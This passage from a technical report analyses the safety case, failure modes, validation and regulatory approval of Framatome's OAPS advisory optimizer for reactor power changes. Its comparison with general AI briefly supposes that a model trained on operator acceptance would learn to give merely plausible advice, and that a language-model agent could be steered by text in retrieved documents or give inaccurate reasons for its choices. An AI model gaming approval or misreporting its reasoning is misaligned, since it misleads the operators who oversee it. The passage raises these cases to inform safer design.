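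The software's effect is also hard to isolate. Isar 2 began to change power more often at about the time it introduced ALFC, and it also adapted its maintenance. An unchanged number of events could mean that automation offset the risks of flexible operation, or that those risks were already small. Exelon could compare two nearly identical stations, and the difference between them was the first sign of trouble. No one has published a similar comparison between plants with and without ALFC.

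For evaluating an advisor, the biggest gap in these records is the mistakes that operators catch. Exelon had to notify the NRC because its reactors had exceeded a license condition. An operator who ignores an implausible boron dose on the screen has not exceeded one, so the error would normally not appear in a regulator's event reports. Those reports therefore include errors that operators missed but few that they caught, and researchers cannot use them to calculate how often operators catch bad advice.

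A plant that adopts OAPS could collect this information by recording every recommendation, the operator's action and the core's later behavior. If operators followed 990 of 1,000 recommendations, engineers could examine the ten they rejected and a sample of those they followed to find out which were wrong. Unlike the simulator trials, this log would cover months of routine use.

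## Safety analysis: how a system that meets its goal can still reduce safety

No plant has published figures on how often operators catch bad advice, so the safety case for a system like OAPS has to rest largely on an argument about barriers. Dupré and Grossetête give the core of it when they write that OAPS needs minimal safety classification because it only shows recommendations. The full argument runs as follows:

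1. The system only advises, and people carry out every action.
2. Operators will notice bad advice.
3. Operating limits and the protection system will catch what operators miss.
4. These barriers fail independently of one another.
5. A fault in the advisor therefore matters little.

Independence makes the argument powerful, because it allows engineers to multiply the probabilities of failure:

$$P = p_{advice} \times p_{operator} \times p_{limits} \times p_{protection}$$

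Suppose that one recommendation in 1,000 is seriously wrong, operators miss one bad recommendation in 10, monitoring of the operating limits misses one in 100, and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. Only one recommendation in 10 billion would be seriously wrong and get past every barrier. These invented numbers show how combining modest barriers can produce a very strong safety claim.

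### Advice and control

If operators follow nearly everything OAPS recommends, its influence on the plant approaches that of an automatic controller.

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators sort AI systems by their autonomy and by the significance of a failure (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, 2024). At low autonomy, people can verify an output before they act on it, provided they have enough time. Framatome advertises OAPS for urgent grid requests and "reactor contingencies", when operators have the least time to check.

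Equipment without a safety role can also affect safety. An NRC review guide (1997) lists "safety implications of control systems" among the generic issues that the designer of a new plant must resolve.

### Whether operators can recognize bad advice

To check a recommended dilution, an operator needs to know how much xenon the core contains and how fast that amount is changing, but no instrument measures either. The operator can compare the recommendation with experience or with a plan prepared earlier, but the clearest evidence is the axial offset, which responds only after the added water reaches the core. Automation bias also makes the operator less likely to check thoroughly.

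Correct advice can also look wrong, because OAPS recommends moving the axial offset away from its reference to cancel a xenon oscillation quickly. In the earlier example, the iodine imbalance was +5 points, and holding the axial offset at −5 removed it in 6.6 hours. If the program's estimate of the imbalance had the wrong sign, it would recommend an axial offset of +5 instead, and the imbalance would not shrink. In both cases, the operator would see a 5-point deviation that the software presents as intentional. If the advice was wrong, the operator might wait hours for evidence of the mistake.

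Operators who get used to deliberate deviations may also stop treating a drifting axial offset as a warning. Bye asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". The display could show the planned size and end time of each deliberate deviation, so that operators can recognize one that goes further or lasts longer than planned.

### What limits and protection catch

US design criteria, quoted in the NRC guide, require controls to keep the plant's variables within prescribed ranges. They also require the protection system to act automatically so that foreseeable disturbances do not push the fuel past its design limits.

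The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text, describes a protection system with two independent trains of circuits. When they detect an unsafe condition, they cut the power to the rod drives, so the rods fall into the core. Section 9.1, on neutron detectors outside the core, gives the settings for high power. The system blocks further rod withdrawal if any one of four channels reaches 103% of full power, and shuts down the reactor if two reach 109%.

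These functions defend strongly against a power surge, but much of the bad advice OAPS could give would not cause one. At half power, a wrong boron dose mainly moves the rods and shifts the axial offset, while total power continues to follow the turbine.

The operating limit on axial imbalance is the more relevant barrier. According to *Axial Flux Difference*, an online reference article, the limit keeps power peaks in the core consistent with the assumptions of the safety analyses. A plant outside the limit may be running normally, but its accident analysis may no longer apply. Correcting the imbalance is usually the operators' job, so this barrier depends partly on the same people who accepted the advice.

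Some harm does not cross any monitored limit until late, as the fuel corrosion at Brokdorf showed.

### Shared sensors

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the argument. In the Westinghouse design, each of the four power channels has an upper and a lower neutron detector. The sum of their signals gives reactor power, and the difference gives the axial imbalance. The same detectors send signals to the protection system, the automatic rod control and the operators' meters.

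A comparator raises an alarm when two channels differ by more than 2% of full power. This detects drift in a single channel, but not an error that affects all four equally. Calibration can cause such an error because technicians adjust the power channels to match the heat balance of the steam generators, the calculation that was wrong at Byron. Byron's protection equipment was separate from that calculation, but staff may have used the calculation to calibrate it. If they did, a shutdown setting of 109% would have corresponded to about 111.9% of licensed power at Unit 1.

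The axial imbalance meters have a similar dependence, since staff calibrate them against measurements from inside the core. Suppose a faulty calibration makes all four channels read 2 points too low. If OAPS uses these channels, it will steer the displayed axial offset to zero while the true value is +2. The operator will see zero, and the limit alarm will stay silent. At a displayed value of +4, the true value would be +6, which is outside a 5-point limit.

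The detectors inside the core belong to a completely independent system, according to NRC's *Neutron Monitoring Systems*, but plants of this design use that system only periodically. An advisor that took readings from inside the core, as in one arrangement in Framatome's 2025 patent application, would depend less on the operators' meters.

Even rare shared errors can account for most of the estimated failure rate. Suppose that 1% of bad recommendations come from a sensor fault that also misleads the operator and the limit monitor. Only the protection system can then stop the error, and these cases alone get past every barrier once in a billion recommendations, ten times the original estimate. The claim that a fault in the advisor matters little is therefore less convincing for a small, steady bias in a shared measurement than for a sudden, obvious error.

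### Six types of failure

| Failure | Example at a reactor | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | The goal counts only boron, so the rods do more of the work, and the formula ignores wear on their drives | Maintenance records, perhaps months later |
| Wrong or outdated model | After refueling, the program still uses coefficients for the old core | Comparing old forecasts with later measurements |
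| Bad measurement | The boron meter freezes while operators dilute the coolant | Comparing the reading with the amount of water injected |
| Late or infeasible solution | The dispatcher reverses a ramp, and time runs out before the search finds a plan within the limits | Checking every plan against the limits before display |
| Wrong operator input | An operator enters a ramp for 15:00 instead of 14:00, so the advice to add boron comes an hour late | Comparing the entry with the turbine's own schedule |
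| Tampering | An intruder changes a measurement or the dose on the screen | Authenticating the data and calculating the dose separately |

If the goal or an operator input is wrong, the software still works as its programmers intended, so testing the code will not expose the problem.

Theos and colleagues warn that intruders could interfere with a digital twin's recommendations. A one-way data link from the plant to the advisor would prevent an intruder from using the advisor to send commands to the plant, but false advice could still affect the plant if an operator followed it.

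Several reactors could also have the same software fault, a type of common-cause failure that the three regulators mention. A sudden change in wind power could then prompt the same bad advice at all of them within minutes.

### A boron reading frozen for 30 minutes

This example uses the illustrative core from earlier, with 250 tonnes of coolant containing 1,000 ppm of boron. Xenon is rising, so the operators need to remove 6 ppm of boron every ten minutes. Removing 10 ppm too much lowers the axial offset by 1 point, because the automatic controller inserts the rods to compensate.

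The operators follow every recommendation, each dose takes full effect before the next prompt, and the program calculates the dose from the boron reading alone. Just after 14:00, the meter freezes at 1,000 ppm.

| Time | Boron needed (ppm) | Boron reading (ppm) | Actual boron (ppm) | Axial offset error (points) | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | Remove 6 ppm |
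| 14:10 | 994 | 1,000 | 994 | 0 | Remove 12 ppm |
| 14:20 | 988 | 1,000 | 982 | −0.6 | Remove 18 ppm |
| 14:30 | 982 | 964 (meter recovers) | 964 | −1.8 | Add 12 ppm |

In half an hour, the operators have injected about 9 tonnes of fresh water, twice the amount needed, and now have to add boron back. The axial offset has stayed within its 5-point limit, and nothing has triggered the protection system. If the meter had remained frozen, the program would have kept the dilution pumps running continuously from 14:30, and the axial offset would have passed the limit shortly before 14:50.

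An attentive operator has several clues. The rods are moving in and power is shifting towards the bottom of the core, which are signs of too much dilution, yet the program recommends more dilution. The boron reading has also not changed since several tonnes of fresh water were added.

A few lines of conventional code could make the same comparison. By 14:20, the operators have injected enough water to remove 18 ppm, so the meter should read 982 ppm. An alarm set to a discrepancy of 10 ppm would sound then, before the largest dose. It would use the flow meter on the injection line and need no model of the core.

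A more sophisticated advisor would also use the axial offset and rod position, and might detect the conflict itself. But it could instead attribute the conflict to xenon, and the error would then spread to its forecast. A real injection circuit would also slow recovery, because part of the last dose would still be on its way to the core when the meter recovered.

### Using up margin when nothing fails

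An optimizer can reduce safety even with accurate sensors, a good model and a careful operator. Under a hard constraint, axial offset errors of 0 and 4.9 points are equally acceptable. An optimizer set to save water will therefore use whatever part of the permitted band saves water, and one set to find the fastest ramp will move towards whichever limit prevents a faster ramp.

How much this matters depends on the disturbances that the plan leaves out. Suppose these shift the axial offset by a normally distributed random amount. A standard deviation of 1 point is close to the forecasting error Ma and colleagues found at a real plant. The table also assumes, without data, that a person working without an advisor would have twice that variation. The planned error of 4.2 points comes from the half-dilution plan in the earlier example.

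| Case | Planned axial offset error (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Chance of being outside the 5-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone, aiming for the reference | 0 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Advisor with the axial offset goal | 0 | 1 | About 1 in 1.7 million |
| Advisor with the boron goal | 4.2 | 1 | 21% |
| Advisor with the boron goal, planning within 2 points | 2 | 1 | 0.13% |

Real disturbances produce more extreme values than a normal distribution, so the second figure is too optimistic. The comparison still shows that the same software can make a breach much less likely or much more likely, depending on the goal the operator selects. Planning within tighter limits removes most of the risk but gives up some of the saving.

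A wider band is not always unsafe. In Dupré and Grossetête's effluent test, the band widened only at half power, when the fuel produces less heat. But a long imbalance also skews the xenon, which can keep the power distribution skewed after the plant returns to full power. The imbalance can then bring the plant closer to an automatic shutdown. In plant technical specifications published by the NRC, one shutdown setting is based on the rise in coolant temperature across the core and includes a function of the axial imbalance. Settings of this type become stricter when the imbalance is large.

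For example, suppose the reactor shuts down when the temperature rise reaches 115% of its normal full-power value, and that this setting falls by 1.5 percentage points for each point of imbalance beyond 5. At an imbalance of 9 points, the setting is 109%. A disturbance that takes the temperature rise to 110% would then shut the reactor down, but would not if the core were balanced.

The shutdown itself is safe if the protection system works. But the rate of accidents in which protection fails is

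$$F = D \times q$$

where D is the number of demands on the protection system per year and q is the probability that it fails on a demand. With one demand every two years and a failure probability of one in 100,000, protection fails when needed once in 200,000 years. Doubling the demands halves that interval, although the protection equipment is as reliable as before.

The three regulators give a similar example. An AI system reviews maintenance data for the turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, which shuts down the reactor more often and places "undue demand on the reactor safety systems". The AI has no role in reactor protection, and it may have met its goal of reducing maintenance.

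### The case that better control reduces demands

Supporters of predictive assistance can reply that operators already make mistakes and that steadier control would keep the plant further from its limits. The table supports this when the goal is to hold the axial offset at its reference. An advisor could also show, before a ramp begins, that the plant will be unable to return to full power on time.

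More frequent power changes could cancel the benefit. If an advisor halves the number of demands per power change but the owner schedules three times as many changes, the yearly number of demands rises by 50%. This is plausible because ALFC made frequent power changes practical and profitable in Germany.

Plants could settle the question by counting automatic shutdowns, other protective actions and breaches of operating limits, with and without the advisor. They would need to report these counts per year and per power change, separately for each goal. Counting shutdowns alone would take a long time. If the rate fell from 0.5 to 0.25 per reactor-year, the expected difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 48 reactor-years with the advisor and 48 without. Measuring the time a plant spends within 1 point of its axial offset limit would give an earlier indication, because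 every power change provides data on it.

Such data will accumulate slowly. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports only limited examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions.

### Safe use of a system that is not itself safe

Bye asks whether people can use AI safely even if the AI itself is not safe, and points to work by Rune Winther of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) argues that people often can. Engineers cannot establish very high reliability by testing alone, and the most capable neural networks are too large to verify formally. The paper therefore recommends designing the surrounding system so that its safety does not depend on the AI. Winther and Sizarta Sarshar presented a paper on the same approach in nuclear control loops at a 2025 conference,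 according to the conference program (ANS, 2025).

Winther and Fredriksen's preferred design keeps the plant's existing controller and its independent safety function. In each control cycle, a monitor checks the state of the plant and selects either the AI or the existing controller to run it. If the AI drives the plant towards a limit, the existing controller takes over, and the safety function remains as the final barrier. The safety case then has to show that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the safety function.

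Without an independent safety function, the designers have to prove much more:

- The monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can recover from the condition it inherits.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

Winther and Fredriksen describe unexpected AI behavior in the preferred design as mainly a reliability problem, because the safety function would stop the plant. Such behavior can still affect safety, because each unnecessary stop is another demand on protection, as the equation for F shows. Their monitor and old controller are meant to keep these stops rare.

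They also exclude interaction between people and AI, which is central to an advisory system. With OAPS, the operator is both the monitor and the old controller, so a convincing but misleading forecast may cause the operator to fail in both roles at once.

Adapted to an advisor, containment would consist of several conventional parts around the optimizer:

- Input checks reject readings that are frozen, out of range or inconsistent with other instruments.
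- Output limits cap the dose or rod movement that the screen can recommend.
- A separate calculation tests each recommendation against the operating limits.
- When a check fails, the screen withdraws the advice and the operators return to their prepared plan.
- The protection system shares no software with the advisor and, where possible, no sensors.

In the frozen-meter example, a cap of 12 ppm per prompt would have reduced the error at 14:30 from 1.8 points to 1.2. The cap has to be in ppm rather than tonnes, because 3 tonnes of fresh water removes 12 ppm at the start of the fuel cycle but only 2.4 ppm at a concentration of 200 ppm. A cap also blocks large doses that are correct. Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that any check on outputs will sometimes reject an action that is better than the conventional one.

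CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also favor bounded inputs and outputs, isolation and the simplest technology that works. They note that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, so confidence may have to come from the architecture around it. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* examines a hypothetical system for detecting anomalies. Regulators and companies in that project found explainability insufficient on its own where the safety implications are high, and still wanted several layers of defense.

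A boundary can contain a failure only if the systems on either side of it are independent. Bye warns of hidden links and of common-cause failures that designers have not thought of. A shared calibration is one such link, and it would not appear on a diagram that shows only data cables.

### Comparison with more general AI

Several concerns about goal-directed AI do not depend on general intelligence and apply fully to a system as narrow as OAPS. Its designers can leave something important out of the goal. Its model can be wrong in conditions they did not expect. The people who supervise it may be unable to judge its output in time.

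OAPS cannot replace its cost function with a goal of its own. Its published cost functions also do not reward deceiving operators, because they contain only physical quantities, such as axial offset and boron, and the score does not improve when operators accept its advice. Developers could create such a reward by training a future version on how often operators accept its recommendations, since advice that merely looked plausible would then score well. Even without that reward, OAPS can mislead operators with a confident forecast based on a bad reading.

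A narrow purpose also makes safety analysis easier. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers can identify the hazards of a system built for one purpose and determine how dependable it must be. If the system relies mainly on a general language model, they must also consider that model's general weaknesses. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend external checks in both cases, but checking a language model's output may itself require AI.

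The difference would matter if a language-model agent set the optimizer's goals. Such an agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps. Theos and colleagues list an "agentic AI-driven" user interface among their requirements for a nuclear digital twin, though they do not propose that it choose goals. Suppose an operator types, "Get us back to full power by 18:00 and keep the waste water down." The agent selects the effluent goal but mistakenly applies the wide axial offset band for half power to the whole run. The optimizer could then produce a plan that meets the goal it was given but goes outside the narrower band required at higher power.

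The optimizer would be as narrow as before, but the complete system would no longer have a fixed, human-written objective. The same request might produce different goals on different days. Text in a retrieved document could influence which goal the agent chooses, which gives an intruder another way to attack the system. The agent might also give an inaccurate reason for its choice, and reading a cost function would not let engineers rule out deception.

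Conventional software could catch the wrong band by comparing it with the licensed limits at each power level, but it could not determine whether the operator cared more about the time or the water. A safer design would let the agent choose only from the existing menu of goals, prevent it from changing the limits, and require the operator to confirm the goal, schedule and limits as numbers before the optimizer starts.

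## Validation and regulatory approval before deployment

Before operators at a mode A plant use OAPS, the plant's owner has to gather evidence that its advice is good enough and that bad advice cannot cause serious harm. Framatome has not named a plant that has taken OAPS through this process, so the sequence below follows published standards and regulators' guidance.

The owner first has to justify using the software. In a 2023 pilot, the British nuclear regulator (ONR) and the Environment Agency tested how they might regulate AI, using mock safety cases written by the consultancy Adelard. They concluded that the owner should set out the benefits of an AI system compared with traditional technology. For OAPS, the comparison is with operators using their current planning tools.

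### Safety classification

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main international standards for nuclear instrumentation and control. Its standard IEC 61226 sorts functions by their importance to safety. Category A functions, such as automatic shutdown, have a principal role in preventing or limiting accidents. Category B functions support those in category A, and category C functions have an indirect role. Functions with no role in safety are left unclassified. A function's category determines how strictly engineers must develop its software.

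*Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes how the United States classifies equipment as nonsafety, important to safety or safety-related. It concludes that the requirements for an AI system depend on its use and classification, and that the system must also meet the ordinary requirements for instrumentation and control because it runs on a digital platform. At the time, plants were using AI only in nonsafety applications.

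Framatome expects minimal classification for OAPS, which probably means category C or unclassified. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC suggest questions relevant to this classification, including whether a tool can introduce a fault and whether people can verify its output by other means. OAPS can introduce an error if it recommends a wrong dose and an operator follows it. Operators can only partly verify its output, because no instrument measures xenon.

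The three regulators define AI as technology that learns from data or experience. Their paper therefore covers the version of OAPS in which a neural network supplies a first guess, but not the physics-based version, which a plant could treat as conventional software. Designers could still keep the requirements for the network low, because its guess goes through the physics-based solver and then a separate check against the limits. They would need to show that a bad guess can only delay the plan or make it less efficient.

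### The steps and the standards

The table lists the documents relevant to each step and the additional work needed if the software controls pumps or rods directly. SSG numbers refer to safety guides from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and IEEE is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

| Step | Main documents | Additional work if the software acts directly |
|---|---|---|
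| Classify the system | SSG-30, IEC 61226 | Treat each possible wrong movement as the start of an accident |
| Write the requirements | SSG-39, IEC 61513, IEC 61839 | Define how equipment behaves when the software stops, and how operators take over |
| Verify the software | IEC 62138 for categories B and C, IEC 60880 for category A, IEEE 1012 | Test the commands to real pumps and rod drives |
| Validate the model | General software standards | Include conditions that only the controller would create |
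| Try it with operators | SSG-51, IEC 61771, NRC review guides | Measure whether crews notice a fault and take over in time |
| Run it beside the plant | ONR's advice on phased deployment | Add a stage in which the software can make only small movements |
| Obtain approval | National rules, such as 10 CFR 50.59 in the United States | Expect the regulator to review the change in advance |
| Monitor it and control updates | IEEE 828 | Switch automatically to a simpler controller when a check fails |

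None of these standards specifically addresses machine learning. IEC's *Nuclear facilities* (2023), a technical report on AI in instrumentation and control, lists operational decision support and intelligent control among possible uses, and AI verification and validation among the challenges. The report is meant to explain the technology and propose a structure for future standards, and it contains no requirements.

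IEC 63413, *Nuclear power plants*, published by the IEC in March 2026, covers the qualification of platforms (hardware and basic software) for systems important to safety. A classified controller would probably need a qualified platform, but an unclassified advisor on an ordinary computer would not.

In September 2025, the IAEA published a technical report, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, which covers the design, development, deployment and maintenance of AI systems. The report contains expert advice and does not represent a consensus of the agency's member states, so a plant cannot demonstrate compliance with it as it can with a standard.

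Software can act directly on a reactor without being in the highest safety category. Framatome's ALFC, for example, moves rods and injects boron at Gösgen but is not part of the protection system. Engineers still have to show that the plant's accident analyses cover the worst thing such a controller could do. In the illustrative core described earlier, fresh-water pumps left running at 10 kg/s for half an hour would lower the boron concentration from 1,000 ppm to about 930 ppm. The existing analysis of accidental dilution would have to cover at least that large a drop.

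### Requirements and software verification

A requirement is useful only if someone can test it. The alarm from the frozen-meter example can be written as a testable requirement: "OAPS shall withdraw its advice within two minutes if the boron reading disagrees with the injected volume by more than 10 ppm." A requirement such as "OAPS shall give reliable advice" is too vague to test.

The requirements also have to describe how people and software share the work. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recommend describing which functions the AI performs, which people perform, and how people can intervene. For OAPS, the requirements might state that the operator chooses the goal, OAPS never changes it, and a crew can complete any power change without the software.

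Verification then checks the program against its requirements. Reviewers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test. They also test the solver on problems with known answers and on problems with no solution.

These methods work less well for a neural network. Reviewers can confirm that the program loads the right weights and multiplies them correctly, but they cannot trace individual weights to requirements. The three regulators warn that many existing verification and validation activities may not be enough to quantify all the errors in an AI system.

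### Validating the model with plant data

The owner also has to compare forecasts with measurements from the plant, because code can be free of errors and still implement the wrong physics. Engineers can check the parts of a physical model separately. For example, plants measure how strongly the rods and boron affect the new core after refueling, and engineers can compare these values with the coefficients in OAPS before the first power change.

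A network offers no such separate check, so developers validate it on data they kept out of training. In the usual test, described in Nuclear Engineering International's account of the US gap analysis discussed below, the error on the reserved data should be close to the error on the training data. If engineers reserve random minutes from a power change and train on the rest, each test minute will have nearly identical neighbors in the training data, and the network will look better than it is. Reserving whole power changes is stricter. Reserving the last months of a fuel cycle is stricter still, and closer to real use, because a working advisor has to forecast conditions that have not happened yet.

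Suppose the owner requires 95% of forecasts to fall within 1 point of the measured axial offset. Ma and colleagues tested a network on data from a Chinese plant, and 95% of its errors fell between −1.7 and +1.6 points, so it would not meet this requirement. The owner could reject the network or plan within tighter limits, for example by subtracting 1.7 points from a 5-point limit and planning within 3.3 points.

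Participants in the first cycle of the international RegLab project identified data assurance as critical for any AI safety case. NEA reports that they wanted well-governed, representative data and did not consider a large quantity of data sufficient. For OAPS, the owner would have to record which instruments produced each reading, when technicians last calibrated them, and how many late-cycle ramps, reversals and instrument faults the data include. A million readings from steady operation at full power would provide little information about a return to full power 80% of the way through the fuel cycle.

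### Operator trials and running beside the plant

The next step is a trial in a full-scope simulator. Besides the comparisons and wrong advice discussed earlier, the trial should include runs in which the software becomes unavailable partway through a ramp. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also want training programs to teach people to recognize AI failures, intervene and bring the AI back into use. They say displays may need to show uncertainty and the system may need an alarm for questionable performance.

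OAPS could then run beside the plant without influencing it, which engineers call shadow operation. It would receive live measurements through a one-way link, and engineers would record its advice without showing it to the operators.

Shadow operation tests forecasts better than it tests advice. Engineers can feed the operators' actual injections into the model and compare the predicted axial offset with the measured one. But if OAPS recommends 12 tonnes of fresh water and the operator injects 8, engineers can only estimate what 12 tonnes would have done, usually with another model.

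The trial also covers only the conditions that operators create. For example, the OAPS strategy for canceling xenon oscillations relies on deviations from the reference that operators rarely make, so months of accurate shadow forecasts near the reference would provide little evidence for it. ONR's advice from the British pilot is to assume that existing training data are no longer adequate when an AI system moves to a new operation or phase, and to analyze the hazards of each deployment mode separately. Showing the system's advice to operators for the first time is such a move.

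ONR also recommends introducing AI systems in phases. A plant might first show operators the standard axial offset advice early in the fuel cycle, when errors are easy to correct. It could add late-cycle ramps after comparing the advice with results, and leave the water-saving strategy until last because it leaves less margin to the limits. The shadow trial would need to last at least one full fuel cycle, typically 12 to 18 months, to include the period when dilution is weak.

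### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

A program such as OAPS normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same inputs. The element of chance comes from the situations it meets. Let p be the probability that it fails in a situation drawn at random from real use. If n tests are independent and representative of that use, the probability that it passes all of them is

$$(1-p)^n$$

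To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, engineers need enough tests that a program with a failure rate of p would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Engineers call this approximation the rule of three. It holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The table gives the exact number of tests, the time they would take at a plant that makes one power change a day, and the computing time if each test took 312 seconds, the average for a two-day run with the optimizer in Framatome's October study.

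| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | At one power change a day | On one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 month | 2.5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 months | 26 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 years | 11 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 82 years | 108 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 8,200 years | 30 years |

Demonstrating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests if none fail and about 47,400 if one fails. If engineers fix the fault, they cannot count the earlier tests, because the corrected program is a new one.

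The last column makes the problem look solvable. With 100 cores, three million tests would take less than four months. But the calculation is valid only if the tests represent real use, and a simulator leaves out some of what happens at a plant. Suppose that a share ε of real situations is missing from the tests. In the worst case, the program fails in all of them, and then

$$p_{real} \le p_{tested} + \varepsilon$$

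If one power change in 500 involves a type of sensor fault that the simulator does not include, then ε, the share of situations the tests omit, is 0.002. No number of simulated successes can then support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 500. To claim 1 in 10,000, the owner would have to know that the tests omit fewer than one situation in 10,000, and testing cannot establish that.

Software updates also limit the evidence available for each version. If engineers retrain a network at every refueling, 18 months apart, a plant with one power change a day collects about 550 results per version. Even without a single failure, those results rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 180. To include results from earlier versions, engineers must argue that retraining did not affect reliability, and the reliability claim then depends partly on that argument.

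CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that no method exists to quantify an AI component's failure probability. The rule of three is consistent with this because its upper bound on that probability depends on assumptions about the tests and the software that engineers cannot currently confirm for most AI systems. The regulators also believe testing alone cannot provide significant assurance that most AI systems are safe, because the systems have too many internal states. OECD NEA's *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project* describes a panel on which Canadian, German and American experts stressed validation and the quantification of uncertainty.

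The same calculation applies to protection systems. Besides testing, their engineers rely on logic simple enough to analyze completely, several channels that perform the same task, and plant failure records for many identical components. An optimizer whose model of the core changes has few of these advantages.

Validation by testing is feasible when the system has a low safety classification. If the safety case needs to assume only that fewer than one power change in 100 brings seriously wrong advice, 299 representative tests with no such advice are enough to support that assumption with 95% confidence. The rest of the safety case then depends on the operators, the limits and the protection system.

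### Approval

In the United States, 10 CFR 50.59 allows a plant's owner to make many changes without prior NRC approval. The owner must show, among other things, that the change does not alter the technical specifications, increase the frequency or consequences of accidents more than minimally, or create a new type of accident. If the change fails any of the rule's criteria, the owner must apply for a license amendment.

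An advisor that holds the axial offset at its reference within existing limits could plausibly pass review. Widening the permitted band to save water would need new safety analysis and might need a license amendment. Software that operates the boron pumps would be harder to approve, mainly because a software fault might cause a kind of dilution accident that the plant's safety analysis does not cover.

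British plants also grade modifications by safety significance, and ONR can require its agreement before the more significant ones go ahead. French plants need the regulator's authorization for some changes and only have to declare others. Approval in one country does not apply in another. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC state that each regulator may want its own assessment even if another has accepted a similar use.

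Their paper uses an AI advisor for control room operators as an example. No standard deals specifically with such a system, so they would expect the owner to collect the applicable standards on control rooms, software and classification, look for features of the AI that these do not cover, and propose a way to manage each remaining risk. For OAPS with a neural network, the owner might find no accepted test for the network's training data and add a conventional program that checks every plan.

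### Monitoring and updates

A model that was accurate at approval can become inaccurate later. The three regulators distinguish data drift, in which the situations change, from model drift, in which the model no longer describes the system. OAPS would be subject to data drift if the grid dispatcher started requesting two power changes a day instead of one, and to model drift if burnup changed the core more than expected and made the model's coefficients wrong.

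The simplest check compares past forecasts with the measurements that followed. Suppose the errors normally average zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of 36 independent errors then has a standard deviation of 1/√36, or about 0.17 points. An alarm set at 0.33 points in either direction would give a false alarm in about 5% of checks and would detect a steady bias of 0.5 points about 84% of the time. Successive ten-minute forecasts are not independent, so 36 of them provide much less information than forecasts from 36 separate power changes. The check would also miss a calibration error shared by the forecasts and the measurements.

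Engineers need to distinguish new inputs from software changes. OAPS recalculates its xenon estimate whenever measurements arrive, without any change to the program. New core coefficients after refueling, a revised cost function, a retrained network and a security patch all change the program. For each such change, the owner would record the version, repeat the tests that the change could affect, run the new version in the background before operators see its advice, and keep the old version ready to restore.

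Retraining deserves the most caution. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that it can introduce new biases or fit the model too closely to its latest data. A network retrained on recent late-cycle ramps might forecast those better but early-cycle ramps worse, so the owner would have to repeat the early-cycle tests. A system that kept learning during operation would be harder to approve, because it would soon differ from the tested version.

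### Whether existing rules suffice

In October 2024, the NRC published the Southwest Research Institute's gap analysis of NRC rules. The NRC says the analysis covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the analysts asked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it gave adequate guidance for evaluating AI. They found possible gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. The last column of the table shows how each category applies to OAPS.

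| Category | The gap | Relevance to OAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person performs a task | Low while operators carry out the advice, high if the software acts |
| Special computations | Guidance is too thin to evaluate calculations made with AI | High if a neural network supplies part of the forecast |
| Preoperational and initial testing | Lists of systems to test may omit AI | High, because a plant could follow the list and never test the advisor |
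| Habitability under autonomous operation | Guides protect people in the control room, but an autonomous plant may have none | None |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people do this work | Moderate, if software monitors the forecasts |
| Software for safety-related uses | Existing guides are adequate but may need additions for AI | High only if OAPS receives a higher classification |
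| Radiation safety support | Only certified professionals may perform some tasks | None |
| Training and human factors | AI may change what operators do and need to learn | High |

The NRC concluded that its framework is generally sufficient for AI, though specific areas could use clarification. Most US regulations require an action without specifying that a person perform it. They also leave plants free to choose most calculation methods. The rules call for physics-based methods in some cases, including models of emergency core cooling and of cracking in metal, but OAPS performs neither calculation.

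There is also a practical case for keeping the present rules. The Oak Ridge report favors filling gaps with guidance because new regulations could add uncertainty and discourage development. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, argued for a flexible framework at the NRC workshop.

The argument against flexible rules is that they can leave applicants unsure what is required. Matt Dennis, who leads the NRC's AI strategy work, said in February 2025 that the regulations were flexible enough but that qualities such as explainability were harder to verify, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*. He also noted that few consensus standards exist. In September, Dennis (2025) added in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that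 without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete.

The NRC working group Dennis reported on compared nine options. The four it liked least were changing nothing, writing new regulations, revising guides one by one, and relying on general AI standards. It preferred several kinds of guidance, from an internal desk guide to a single regulatory guide for all AI uses, starting with the topics where plants are most likely to use AI. The NRC's statement that its framework is "generally sufficient" therefore describes the regulations better than the guidance available to applicants.

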